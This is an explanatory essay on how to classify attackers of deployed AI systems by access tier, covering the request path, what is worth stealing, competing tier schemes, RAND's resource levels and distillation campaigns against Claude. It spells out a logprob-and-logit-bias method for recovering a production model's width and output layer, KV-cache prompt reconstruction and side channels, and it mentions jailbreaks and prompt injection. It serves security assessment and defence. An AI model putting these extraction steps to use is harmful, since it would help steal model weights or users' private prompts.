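# Attacker access tiers for AI deployments, from remote API use to physical possession of the hardware

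## What there is to protect in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the machines, software and network links through which people use it. The model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the system answers requests. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. The surrounding equipment is mostly ordinary computing hardware, and much of it usually belongs to someone other than the company that trained the model. Companies that train models often rent the processors that run them, and some customers install another company's model on their own machines.

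What an attacker can do to a deployed AI system depends heavily on how close they are to it. A stranger with an account can send questions and read replies. An administrator at the data centre can read the machine's memory, and a thief who has taken the machine can do even more. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on the software and hardware under AI systems, sorts attackers into four tiers by how close they are. The tiers mean little unless we know what an attacker could steal or break and where in the system it is.

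### One request, from keyboard to GPU and back

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft contract into a chat assistant and asks for a summary.

TLS (the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser) hides the words sent over a network, but not the size or timing of the packets, which form a revealing pattern when a reply streams back a few words at a time. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) inferred the topics of users' prompts from such patterns in tests on 28 popular models. A leak through timing, power use, traffic size or another by-product of computation is called a side channel.

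TLS ends at the API gateway, where the provider checks the customer's API key and passes the request to its internal systems. From there on, the contract is in plain text. OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt traffic to its US and EU addresses, so the first computer to hold the readable prompt after it leaves the customer may belong to Cloudflare rather than OpenAI.

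The text also goes into logs. By default, OpenAI keeps records that may include prompts and replies for up to 30 days to catch abuse, and keeps document indexes until the customer deletes them. Some customers can get an exemption. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request, except for images that a filter flags as possible child abuse material. This leaves less on disk for a thief to find later, but it doesn't protect the contract while the servers are processing it.

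The inference server, the program that runs the model, sits behind the gateway. *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025) traces a request through vLLM, an open-source inference server. The server first cuts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn these numbers back into text, so this step does not encrypt the request. A scheduler then packs several users' requests into one batch. In the paper's example, three requests of 3, 5 and 12 tokens arrive at a server with room for ten tokens per step. The server processes both short requests and two tokens of the long one. In the next step, it produces the first token of each short request's reply and uses the remaining room for eight more tokens of the long request. A contract that one user submits can therefore share a process, and a single block of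 numbers on the GPU, with strangers' requests.

According to vLLM's *Security* documentation, the server's own key check covers only some of its endpoints. Others let anyone who can reach them run or pause the model. The documentation therefore recommends a separate gateway that allows requests only to endpoints on a list. An assessor who is told that "the API requires a key" should ask which program enforces this. Traffic between machines that share the work is also unencrypted by default, and the operator is responsible for putting those machines on an isolated network.

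The inference server runs on an operating system, whose core, the kernel, controls which memory and files each program can access. On Linux, the administrator account is called root, and it can normally read the memory of every program on the machine, including the inference server. Programs use devices such as GPUs through system software called drivers. Everything sent to the GPU passes through its driver, so a tampered driver is about as bad as a hostile administrator.

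Cloud companies add another layer, the hypervisor. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the component that manages the guest operating systems on a host and controls the flow of instructions between them and the hardware. The customers who share a machine, called tenants, each get a virtual machine and may have root access inside it, but whoever runs the hypervisor has more control than any of them. A container is a lighter partition that packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from its neighbours. All the containers on a host use the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017), in *Application Container Security Guide*, advised operators to run containers of only one sensitivity level on any one kernel.

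When the service starts, the weights move from storage into the processor's main memory and then across a link into GPU memory, where they stay while the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes that link as unencrypted in ordinary deployments and the copy in GPU memory as plaintext. It adds that serving software lays the weights out in large, regular blocks. Someone who obtains only the raw bytes can therefore work out where each layer begins and what its values are.

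A model's size protects it a little. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 810 gigabytes. If the model is split evenly across sixteen GPUs, each holds about 50 gigabytes, so an attacker who can read one GPU's memory gets about a sixteenth of the model.

As the GPU works through the contract, it stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache (KV cache), so that it need not compute them again for each new word of the reply. These numbers look nothing like text, but Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, rebuilt users' prompts from them, so for an assessment the cache is as sensitive as the prompt. Their most general method needs the cache and a copy of the weights. The attacker runs the model locally, tries candidate tokens for the first position until one produces a matching cache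 entry, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. Luo and colleagues report that operators almost always process, send and store the cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the service too much. However, OpenAI's documentation describes the cache entries the company stores as encrypted, with a limit of 24 hours.

The GPU then generates the reply as tokens, the inference server converts them to text, and the gateway encrypts the text and sends it to the lawyer.

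In practice, weights and inputs can't stay encrypted throughout, because the arithmetic needs their actual values and produces the actual outputs, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. Every practical deployment therefore has at least one place where the weights and the prompt are together in readable form, and deployments differ in who can reach that place.

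### What is worth attacking

The weights are the most obvious target. Jain and colleagues point out that a thief can serve or adapt a stolen model at almost no further cost, after the owner has spent months and millions of dollars training it. The owner cannot revoke stolen weights like a stolen password. If a model has dangerous capabilities, its theft does more than commercial harm. For such models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic, following a report by the research institute RAND, recommend defences meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

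The architecture, meaning the order and layout of the model's operations, is a lesser secret, and it is public for openly published models. It is worth protecting in a closed model, partly because knowing it helps an attacker interpret other leaks.

Prompts and replies can contain medical records, contracts and passwords. Training data usually isn't on the serving machine, but pieces of it can be extracted through the model. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted login keys and credit card details this way. Many systems also have a retrieval database, a store of documents that the software searches for material to give the model. These databases often hold each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings are not anonymous. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites work by Morris and colleagues, who reconstructed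 source text from them.

These are all things to keep secret, but security also covers integrity and availability. Confidentiality, or secrecy, fails when someone copies the weights. Integrity fails when someone changes data or results without permission. For example, if another tenant flips a few stored bits in the weights, the model may start to misread road signs, even though no data has leaked. Availability fails when legitimate users can't get an answer, for instance because an intruder has paused the inference server.

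Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers who get into an AI system may now prefer to lower its accuracy, flood its operators with false alarms or slow it down. Assessments tend to focus on theft, but for a fraud detector or a medical device, correct outputs may well be the most important asset, and the weights may hardly matter.

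### Who distrusts whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties to an inference. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from the other two. The user wants to hide prompts and replies from the other two. The company that supplies the computers wants to be able to assure the owner and the user that it can't see the weights, prompts or replies. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating programs in the cloud, assumes that none of these three parties trusts either of the others. Banerjee and colleagues also list hardware makers, software developers and the owners of training data, and warn that tenants sharing the same hardware may spy on a model through side channels.

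| Party | What it has at stake | Why others may fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, architecture, often training data | Can log prompts, or ship a model file with something hidden in it |
| Platform owner | A working service and its customers' trust | Controls the hypervisor and the building; can read memory or switch the service off |
| Other tenants | Their own programs and data | Run code on the same hardware |
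| Users | Prompts, replies, correct answers | Can use queries to extract training data or imitate the model |
| Hardware maker | Chip designs, signing keys | Could build in a backdoor that no software can see |
| Software suppliers | Their code and reputation | Their packages run with the inference server's own permissions |

The last row is easy to forget because people rarely think of an imported package as a party. On 24 March 2026, two versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for routing requests to models, turned out to contain code that sent cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords to an attacker's server. The package is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post. Model files can also contain malicious code. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 more than 100 malicious models turned up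 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The malware relied on a file format that can run code when a program opens the file.

Whether a person is trusted therefore depends on the asset. To their employer, an administrator at a cloud company is the colleague who keeps the machines running. To a model owner who rents those machines, the same administrator is the person most likely to copy the weights, and to the lawyer with the contract, someone who could read it. All of them have to rely on the administrator to keep the service available. Cohere's *Security Model* page describes a service whose prompts even Cohere's staff cannot read, but says the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart it.

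A hospital that buys a scanner with a closed model inside can read the scans, which are its own, but the model's weights are the maker's secret. The maker therefore has to treat the hospital as a possible attacker, one with physical possession of the device and unlimited time. If the same scanner runs a freely downloadable model, this conflict disappears because there are no secret weights to steal. The hospital is then the defender, worried about outsiders who might reach the scans or corrupt the results.

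Likewise, running a model on one's own computer removes the cloud administrator as a potential attacker but leaves others. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) considers three: another program under the same user account, another client of the same local server, and a supplier who provides a malformed model file.

### From the asset to the tier

An attacker with remote software access can only send requests and observe the responses. An attacker with privileged software access controls the operating system, hypervisor, firmware or scheduler that runs the model. With digital hardware access, the attacker's software can observe or disturb the hardware the model runs on, typically by running as another tenant on the same machine. With physical hardware access, the attacker can touch, open, probe or remove the machine.

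An assessment starts from the asset and reaches the attacker's technique late:

1. Name the asset, and say whether the worry is that someone will read it, change it or block it.
2. Name the party who might do so, including parties whom the system's owner trusts for other purposes.
3. Follow the request, and the weights, through the deployment, and mark each place where the asset is readable or open to change.
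4. Work out which of those places the party can reach. The answer puts the party in a tier.
5. Ask which attacks have worked from that tier on comparable systems, and what they cost.
6. Check which of them the existing defences stop, and whether the attacker could climb to a higher tier and get round those defences.

People often start at step five, with an alarming paper about a new attack. Without the first four steps, they can't tell whether anyone capable of the attack has the access to carry it out, or would gain anything the owner minds losing.

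## How to place an attacker in a tier

Banerjee and colleagues pair each of their four tiers with a typical deployment.

Anyone with an account on a hosted API has remote software access. This attacker can affect the machine only indirectly, for instance by sending so much work that other users' requests slow down. They can also try to make the model reveal data through prompt injection, which means writing text that the model mistakes for instructions.

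Privileged software access typically belongs to a cloud administrator whom the customer has no particular reason to trust. An ordinary user who exploits a bug to gain root is in the same tier, because the tier depends on the rights someone has, not on how they got them.

Digital hardware access is common in public clouds, where an attacker can rent space on the target's machine. The attacker's program might read performance counters (the processor's counts of events such as memory reads) or time its own memory accesses to see when another tenant is busy.

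Physical hardware access is usual with edge devices, meaning cameras, vehicles or medical equipment that run the model locally instead of in a data centre. The owner can open the device, connect to its debug port or dump its memory.

### Four questions, in order

Put these questions about one named party at a time:

1. Can they run code of their own on a machine that handles the model? If they can't, and can't touch the machine either, they have remote software access. It is easy to answer "no" too quickly here. Some assistants run code that users write, and if that happens on the model's own server, every customer is running code there.
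2. With what rights does the code run? Control of the operating system, hypervisor, firmware or scheduler means privileged software access.
3. Does the code share hardware with the model? Ordinary rights on the same processor, memory or GPU mean digital hardware access. Ordinary rights on a different machine in the same data centre don't.
4. Can they touch the machine? Ask this even if every other answer was "no". A burglar has no account.

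The assessor should record every "yes", not only the last one. A technician who services the servers may have both a root password and a key to the room, and each allows different attacks.

| Tier | Can observe | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Remote software access | Replies to their own requests, and how long the replies take | Their own prompts, any files the service accepts from them, the load on the service |
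| Privileged software access | Memory, files and logs on the machines they control | The software, the weights, the order of jobs, whether the service runs at all |
| Digital hardware access | Timing, competition for memory and links, performance counters if the operator leaves them on | Some stored bits, through Rowhammer (flipping bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows), and the speed of shared hardware |
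| Physical hardware access | Storage, memory, signals between chips, power use, electromagnetic emissions | Stored data, data moving between chips, the processor's voltage and clock |

The table describes a machine without special protection. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's administrator. Using one is supposed to remove some of the table's entries.

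An attack's tier depends on the access the researchers had when it worked, which the attack's name may not reveal. Banerjee and colleagues classify power and fault-injection attacks as physical access, but they also describe tenants of a shared FPGA (a chip whose circuits the customer can configure) disrupting another tenant's model by disturbing the voltage. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks on TEEs, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that caused faults by abusing the processor's own power-management controls, without anyone having to touch the machine.

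### The middle tiers are only partly ordered

Banerjee and colleagues arrange the tiers by increasing severity, from remote to physical access. This ranks a tenant who rents part of a machine above the administrator who runs it. As a ranking of rights, that is backwards, because the administrator can open the model file while the tenant has to infer the model's layers from tiny delays.

The survey *Hardware-supported Trusted Execution Environments* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) puts these two in the opposite order. It defines a "system software adversary" who has every capability of the programs running alongside the victim and also controls memory and scheduling. This order seems right for a single machine, since whoever runs the hypervisor can start a neighbouring program at any time.

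Swapping the two tiers doesn't fix the order, though, because administrators control different things. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the survey, includes among its privileged attackers someone with administrator rights over a system's document database and perhaps nothing else. That person can plant false documents for the model to rely on but can't watch the GPU, while a tenant on the GPU's machine can watch the GPU but can't edit the documents, so neither is the stronger attacker. Attackers therefore form a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked by strength and others can't.

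Physical access doesn't automatically include the other tiers either. Oesch and colleagues call their four attacker profiles "not a strict hierarchy" and point out that holding a device doesn't by itself give control of its trusted execution. Likewise, a thief who steals a server with encrypted disks has the hardware but can't see new prompts arriving, which the administrator on duty could.

A defence against one tier does not necessarily cover the tiers below it. Renting a whole machine removes the other tenants but leaves the administrator's access unchanged. A TEE is meant to protect against the administrator, but Schneider and colleagues found that most commercial designs explicitly excluded side channels from their security guarantees. A TEE may therefore not stop a tenant who only measures timing.

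### Other scales, and how to translate them

Papers and vendors grade attackers in other ways, and the labels look more alike than they are.

*Cascade* sorts attackers into three classes: remote (T1), privileged (T2) and hardware (T3). T3 includes both the tenant who times a shared cache and the person who clips a monitor onto a circuit board. Banerjee and colleagues built *Cascade* to search for combinations of attacks across a whole AI pipeline, and grouping them together probably does little harm for that purpose. For an assessment, it hides the most useful distinction, because a locked door stops only the person with the monitor. T2 also includes more than attackers with privileged software access, since it covers people who control the training data or the collection of tools that a model can call.

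Schneider and colleagues instead use seven classes. Two are unprivileged neighbours, one of which runs inside its own TEE. Above them are the system software adversary and the startup adversary, who controls how the machine boots. A peripheral adversary controls an attached device, perhaps after taking over its firmware remotely, and so can attack from inside the hardware without physical access. The four-tier scheme counts control of firmware as privileged software access, but this adversary fits that tier only loosely, because the firmware belongs to a device such as a network card and not to the machine that runs the model.

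The last two of the seven classes cover attackers with physical access. A fabric adversary can read disks and external memory and can insert an interposer, a device placed between two components to read or alter the data passing between them, but can't get inside the chip package. An invasive adversary can strip a chip layer by layer or disturb its clock and voltage. Schneider and colleagues knew of no TEE design that defended against the invasive adversary. When a vendor claims "protection against physical attacks", it is therefore worth asking which physical attacks the vendor tested.

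Oesch and colleagues also divide physical access into two classes, but at a different point. Their A3 attacker has captured a device and can read its storage, measure its power use and attempt limited fault injection. Their A4 attacker has a laboratory and can take chips out of their packages and probe them. An attacker who causes errors by briefly disturbing the supply voltage is therefore in A3, the second-highest class on this scale, but in the top class on the other scale.

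Software vendors use FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, to grade flaws in their products. Its attack vector has four values that could pass for tiers:

- Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet.
- Adjacent: the attacker must be on the same local network or within radio range.
- Local: the attacker is logged in to the machine, or gets a user to open a malicious file.
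- Physical: the attacker must touch the machine.

FIRST's CVSS gives a flaw a higher score the farther away the attacker can be, because more people can then use it. The four tiers run the other way, as Banerjee and colleagues rank closer attackers higher because they can do more. Both approaches are reasonable because they rate different things, the flaw in CVSS and the attacker in the tiers.

CVSS also scores the privileges an attack requires separately from the attack vector. A tenant's program and an administrator may both be "local", and only their privileges distinguish them. A "local" attacker can be on the other side of the world, because FIRST's definition includes attacks in which the victim downloads and opens a malicious model file.

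| Attacker | Four tiers | *Cascade* | Schneider and colleagues | Oesch and colleagues | CVSS attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Remote software | T1 | No class | A1, input and query access | Network |
| Another tenant | Digital hardware | T3 | Co-located enclave or unprivileged software | A2, software control | Local |
| Cloud administrator | Privileged software | T2 | System software | A2, software control | Local |
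| Device owner with an interposer | Physical hardware | T3 | Fabric | A3, device capture | Physical |
| Laboratory that opens the chip | Physical hardware | T3 | Invasive | A4, laboratory access | Physical |

These are the nearest matches. The tenant's row shows why a label such as "T3" or "local attacker" is of little use without its definition.

### Two parties without a proper tier

Someone who watches the network between the user and the API gateway sends no requests and can't read the replies, so they have less access than a remote user in that respect, but they can see the size and timing of other people's traffic. CVSS has no separate category for this position and records the need to get onto the network path as a condition of the attack. An assessment can usually grade this observer as remote, provided it names the link being watched. On the internal links between inference servers,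 where vLLM's traffic is unencrypted by default, an observer could read the content itself. That is close to what an administrator sees, although the observer controls nothing.

A hardware supplier fits the tiers less well. Banerjee and colleagues count the manufacturer among the parties to a system but give it no tier. The tiers describe the access an attacker has while the system is running, whereas the manufacturer had its access before shipping the machine. That access was more thorough than any later thief's, but calling it physical access would wrongly suggest locks and cameras as the remedy.

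Other schemes take suppliers out of the ranking. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) defines three attacker positions: an API attacker, an insider with authorised access to data, and a supply chain adversary who can influence dependencies, build inputs or the distribution of model files. Oesch and colleagues treat supply-chain compromise and the theft of signing keys as separate scenarios. Separate treatment is better for hardware suppliers. Software suppliers are easier to place in a tier because their code gets the rights of the system it runs on. A malicious package inside the inference server, for example, has that server's rights and can be placed using the first three questions.

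### Access is not resources

So far nothing has depended on how skilled or rich the attacker is. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the best-known scale for that, with five "operational capacities". Each covers operations up to roughly the size given below.

| Capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
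| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

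By definition, each capacity includes everything the lower ones can do, so this scale is fully ordered. RAND matches each capacity to a security level. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1, and so on up the scale. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most OC5 operations.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from social engineering to armed break-in, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each attacker capacity, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence is generally introduced at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. For example, side-channel attacks scored 1 for the first three capacities and 2 for OC4, and protection against the simplest leaks of electromagnetic signals first appears at SL4. That placement is less certain than it looks, because the experts disagreed a good deal, particularly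 about side channels.

SL1 includes multifactor authentication and access logs. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL3, even authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which works because the weights file is so large.

A single scale handles insiders poorly. A disgruntled researcher has perhaps a few thousand dollars and no team, but RAND puts insiders in OC3 beside crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping makes sense for a company planning its security budget, but it puts insiders with little money in the same tier as well-funded groups that have no access. SL2, one level down, excludes insiders from its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A provider's claim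 to meet SL2 therefore doesn't cover attacks by its own administrators.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same five capacities to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 routes to stealing these, six of them specific to such knowledge, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee out in conversation. A company may need different levels for different assets. In the paper's example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Many of these thieves don't belong in any access tier, because someone like a former employee who remembers how the training worked needs no access to the deployed system.

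For attacks on the deployed system itself, access and resources make a grid, and every cell has plausible occupants.

| | OC1–OC2: little money | OC3: criminal group or insider | OC4–OC5: state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software access | A curious customer | A gang with many stolen accounts | An intelligence service with only the public API |
| Privileged software access | A hobbyist who found an unpatched server | A resentful cloud administrator | A service that has broken into the cloud provider |
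| Digital hardware access | A student renting a cheap virtual machine | A gang renting many, in the hope of landing beside the target | A service renting through a front company |
| Physical hardware access | The owner of a second-hand camera | A burglar with a buyer for the server | A military laboratory with a captured drone |

RAND scores direct physical access at 1 for OC1 and OC2, but it assumes a target with ordinary company security, so the score partly reflects the difficulty of getting into the building. The camera's owner doesn't face that difficulty because they bought the camera. They can try its debug port and read any unencrypted data in its storage, though they probably can't afford to take the chip apart.

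The intelligence service could easily afford the laboratory but has no hardware to examine there. Through the API, it can try to use the model's replies to work out the weights or to train an imitation. RAND gives even OC5 only a 3 for each of these attacks. Those scores date from 2024, and most of the experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about such AI-specific attacks.

The service's position is also the less stable of the two. RAND scores OC5 at 5 both for expanding illegitimate access and for compromising the services and equipment a target uses, so a state that has only API access today may have deeper access next year. The attack may also cost the state less than published estimates suggest. RAND notes that a state reuses tools it has already paid for, and that attacking one more target can cost far less than developing the attack from scratch.

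Oesch and colleagues ask that any security claim include the attacker's budget of queries or measurements, time, equipment, and captured devices. A usable description of an attacker might be: "An engineer at a competitor has bought three of the cameras, can open them, has no account on the maker's servers, and has six weeks and $10,000 to get the weights." The number of cameras matters because opening a chip can ruin it, and an engineer with three can ruin two and still have one to work on.

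## What a remote user or network observer can do

Someone with remote software access sees only what the service sends back. Most of that is text, but some APIs also return the probabilities the model used to choose it. In 2024, researchers used those probabilities to copy part of a commercial model's weights.

### Recovering a layer from the output scores

At each step of a reply, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The last layer produces the scores with a single multiplication. By that point, the earlier layers have condensed the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W, which has V rows (one for each token in the vocabulary) and d columns:

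scores = W · h

The vocabulary size V is usually much larger than the hidden dimension d. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, V is 32,000 and d is 8,192, so 32,000 scores depend on only 8,192 numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used this difference to find d, and a matrix closely related to the output matrix W, through an ordinary API account.

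For example, suppose a toy model has five tokens and d = 2, and three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. The third column is the sum of the first two, and any further prompt will also give a mixture of those two, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The number of independent columns is therefore d.

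A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds this count automatically. This standard calculation measures how far a table of numbers extends in each independent direction. For the three columns above, it gives 13.7, 5.2 and 0. Two values are nonzero, so d is 2. In a real model, rounding errors make the leftover values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the values. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose width they knew, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but gave 757. They concluded that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

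The scores also reveal W in a scrambled form. The first two columns equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know G, and more queries won't help. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave all the scores the same, so the attacker can't tell the two versions apart. The attacker therefore recovers W only "up to an invertible transformation". With a real model, the attacker collects more than d replies in a table Q. The SVD splits it as Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ (this V is a matrix, not the vocabulary size), and U · Σ equals W · G for some unknown d × d matrix G.

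Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every token's score. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. A logprob is the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token in that reply, so the difference between two logprobs in a reply equals the difference between the tokens' scores. The bias could lift any token into the top five, so the researchers repeated this across the vocabulary to rebuild the full list of scores for each prompt.

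OpenAI gave them permission to try the attack on five models and confirmed that they had found the right widths.

| OpenAI model | Width d | Cost of finding d | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

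Stealing a model's last matrix this way is cheap, but the matrix is of limited use. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it would hold about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the model, and a thief can't generate text with it. The width helps a competitor guess the size of the whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer, because the steps in between are not simple multiplications.

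OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the logprobs isn't enough, because an attacker can still work out the scores by using logit bias and seeing which token the model outputs. This takes about 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias stops this version of the attack, but customers use that setting to keep replies within a required format. Refusing requests that use both logit bias and logprobs is a compromise that makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding enough random noise to the scores also works, though it can make the model less useful.

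The prices in the table no longer apply, and the large extraction campaigns that developers reported in 2026 targeted the models' answers. But the weakness can recur, because anyone who serves their own model through an API chooses which fields it returns.

### Distillation copies behaviour

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. An operator sends the teacher many prompts, stores the replies and adjusts the student's weights until it answers similarly. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor does it secretly and against the provider's terms.

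The student doesn't end up with the teacher's weights. A huge number of weight settings would give nearly the same answers to the same prompts, and the one that training reaches depends on the student's starting point. The student may not have the same number of layers as the teacher. It is likely to resemble the teacher most on the kinds of prompts the attacker collected. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a distilled copy.

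The difference between copying a model's behavior and stealing its weights may matter little to a company that sells model access, because a good imitation can still take its customers. Hiding the logprobs doesn't prevent this, since the imitator trains on the text that customers pay for.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company made a similar accusation against Alibaba. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, it counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the numbers were much larger:

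| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The June figures for Alibaba come to only about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many honest customers make. At the later peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. A per-account limit would have caught the peak more easily than the earlier traffic.

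Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the labs mostly reached it through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some labs obtained Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts from intermediaries that had recorded their users' conversations, according to Anthropic, which no limit on SenseTime's own accounts could have prevented.

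A single prompt rarely reveals a campaign, because a request to analyse some data carefully is normal. Thousands of slight variations on such a request are suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts and target the same skill. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect this repetition, and also looks for accounts that share payment methods or act at the same time. To attribute a campaign to a company, it compares IP addresses and request metadata, and sometimes asks other AI developers what they have seen.

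A campaign can continue after it is detected. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, and asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity. To make its answers less useful to a thief, Claude now returns a summary of its step-by-step reasoning instead of the full version, which is especially good training material. Several labs found ways to extract the full reasoning anyway. Stronger protection can also push attackers towards other models. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Anthropic's best-protected public model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

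Google had more success against a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. The campaign was less than a thousandth the size of the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Anthropic is the injured party, and it cites the campaigns in its reports to argue for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, an expert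 who used to run a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the June allegation an attempt to hold China back. He objects mainly to the motive behind the allegation and to the word "attack", and doesn't address the account numbers.

The US government supports the general accusation. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI name six companies and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory is careless in places, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025. It seems safe to believe that large campaigns took place. How much they improved the student models is much less certain, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure that.

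The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. It also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could spoil their training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Identity checks on every new customer would hamper the proxy networks but also turn away some honest customers.

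Distillation can also expose other people's data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed the customers Claude's answers. Some of these requests contained working passwords and internal code. An assessor whose organisation uses a hosted model should therefore ask whether the provider forwards requests to anyone else.

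An attacker with an API account can also attack through the content of prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker may not need an account, because they may hide instructions in an email or web page for someone else's assistant to read. Attackers can also use membership inference to try to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. All of these attacks leave the attacker in the remote tier, unlike a request that exploits a software flaw to take control of the server.

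### What the speed of a reply reveals

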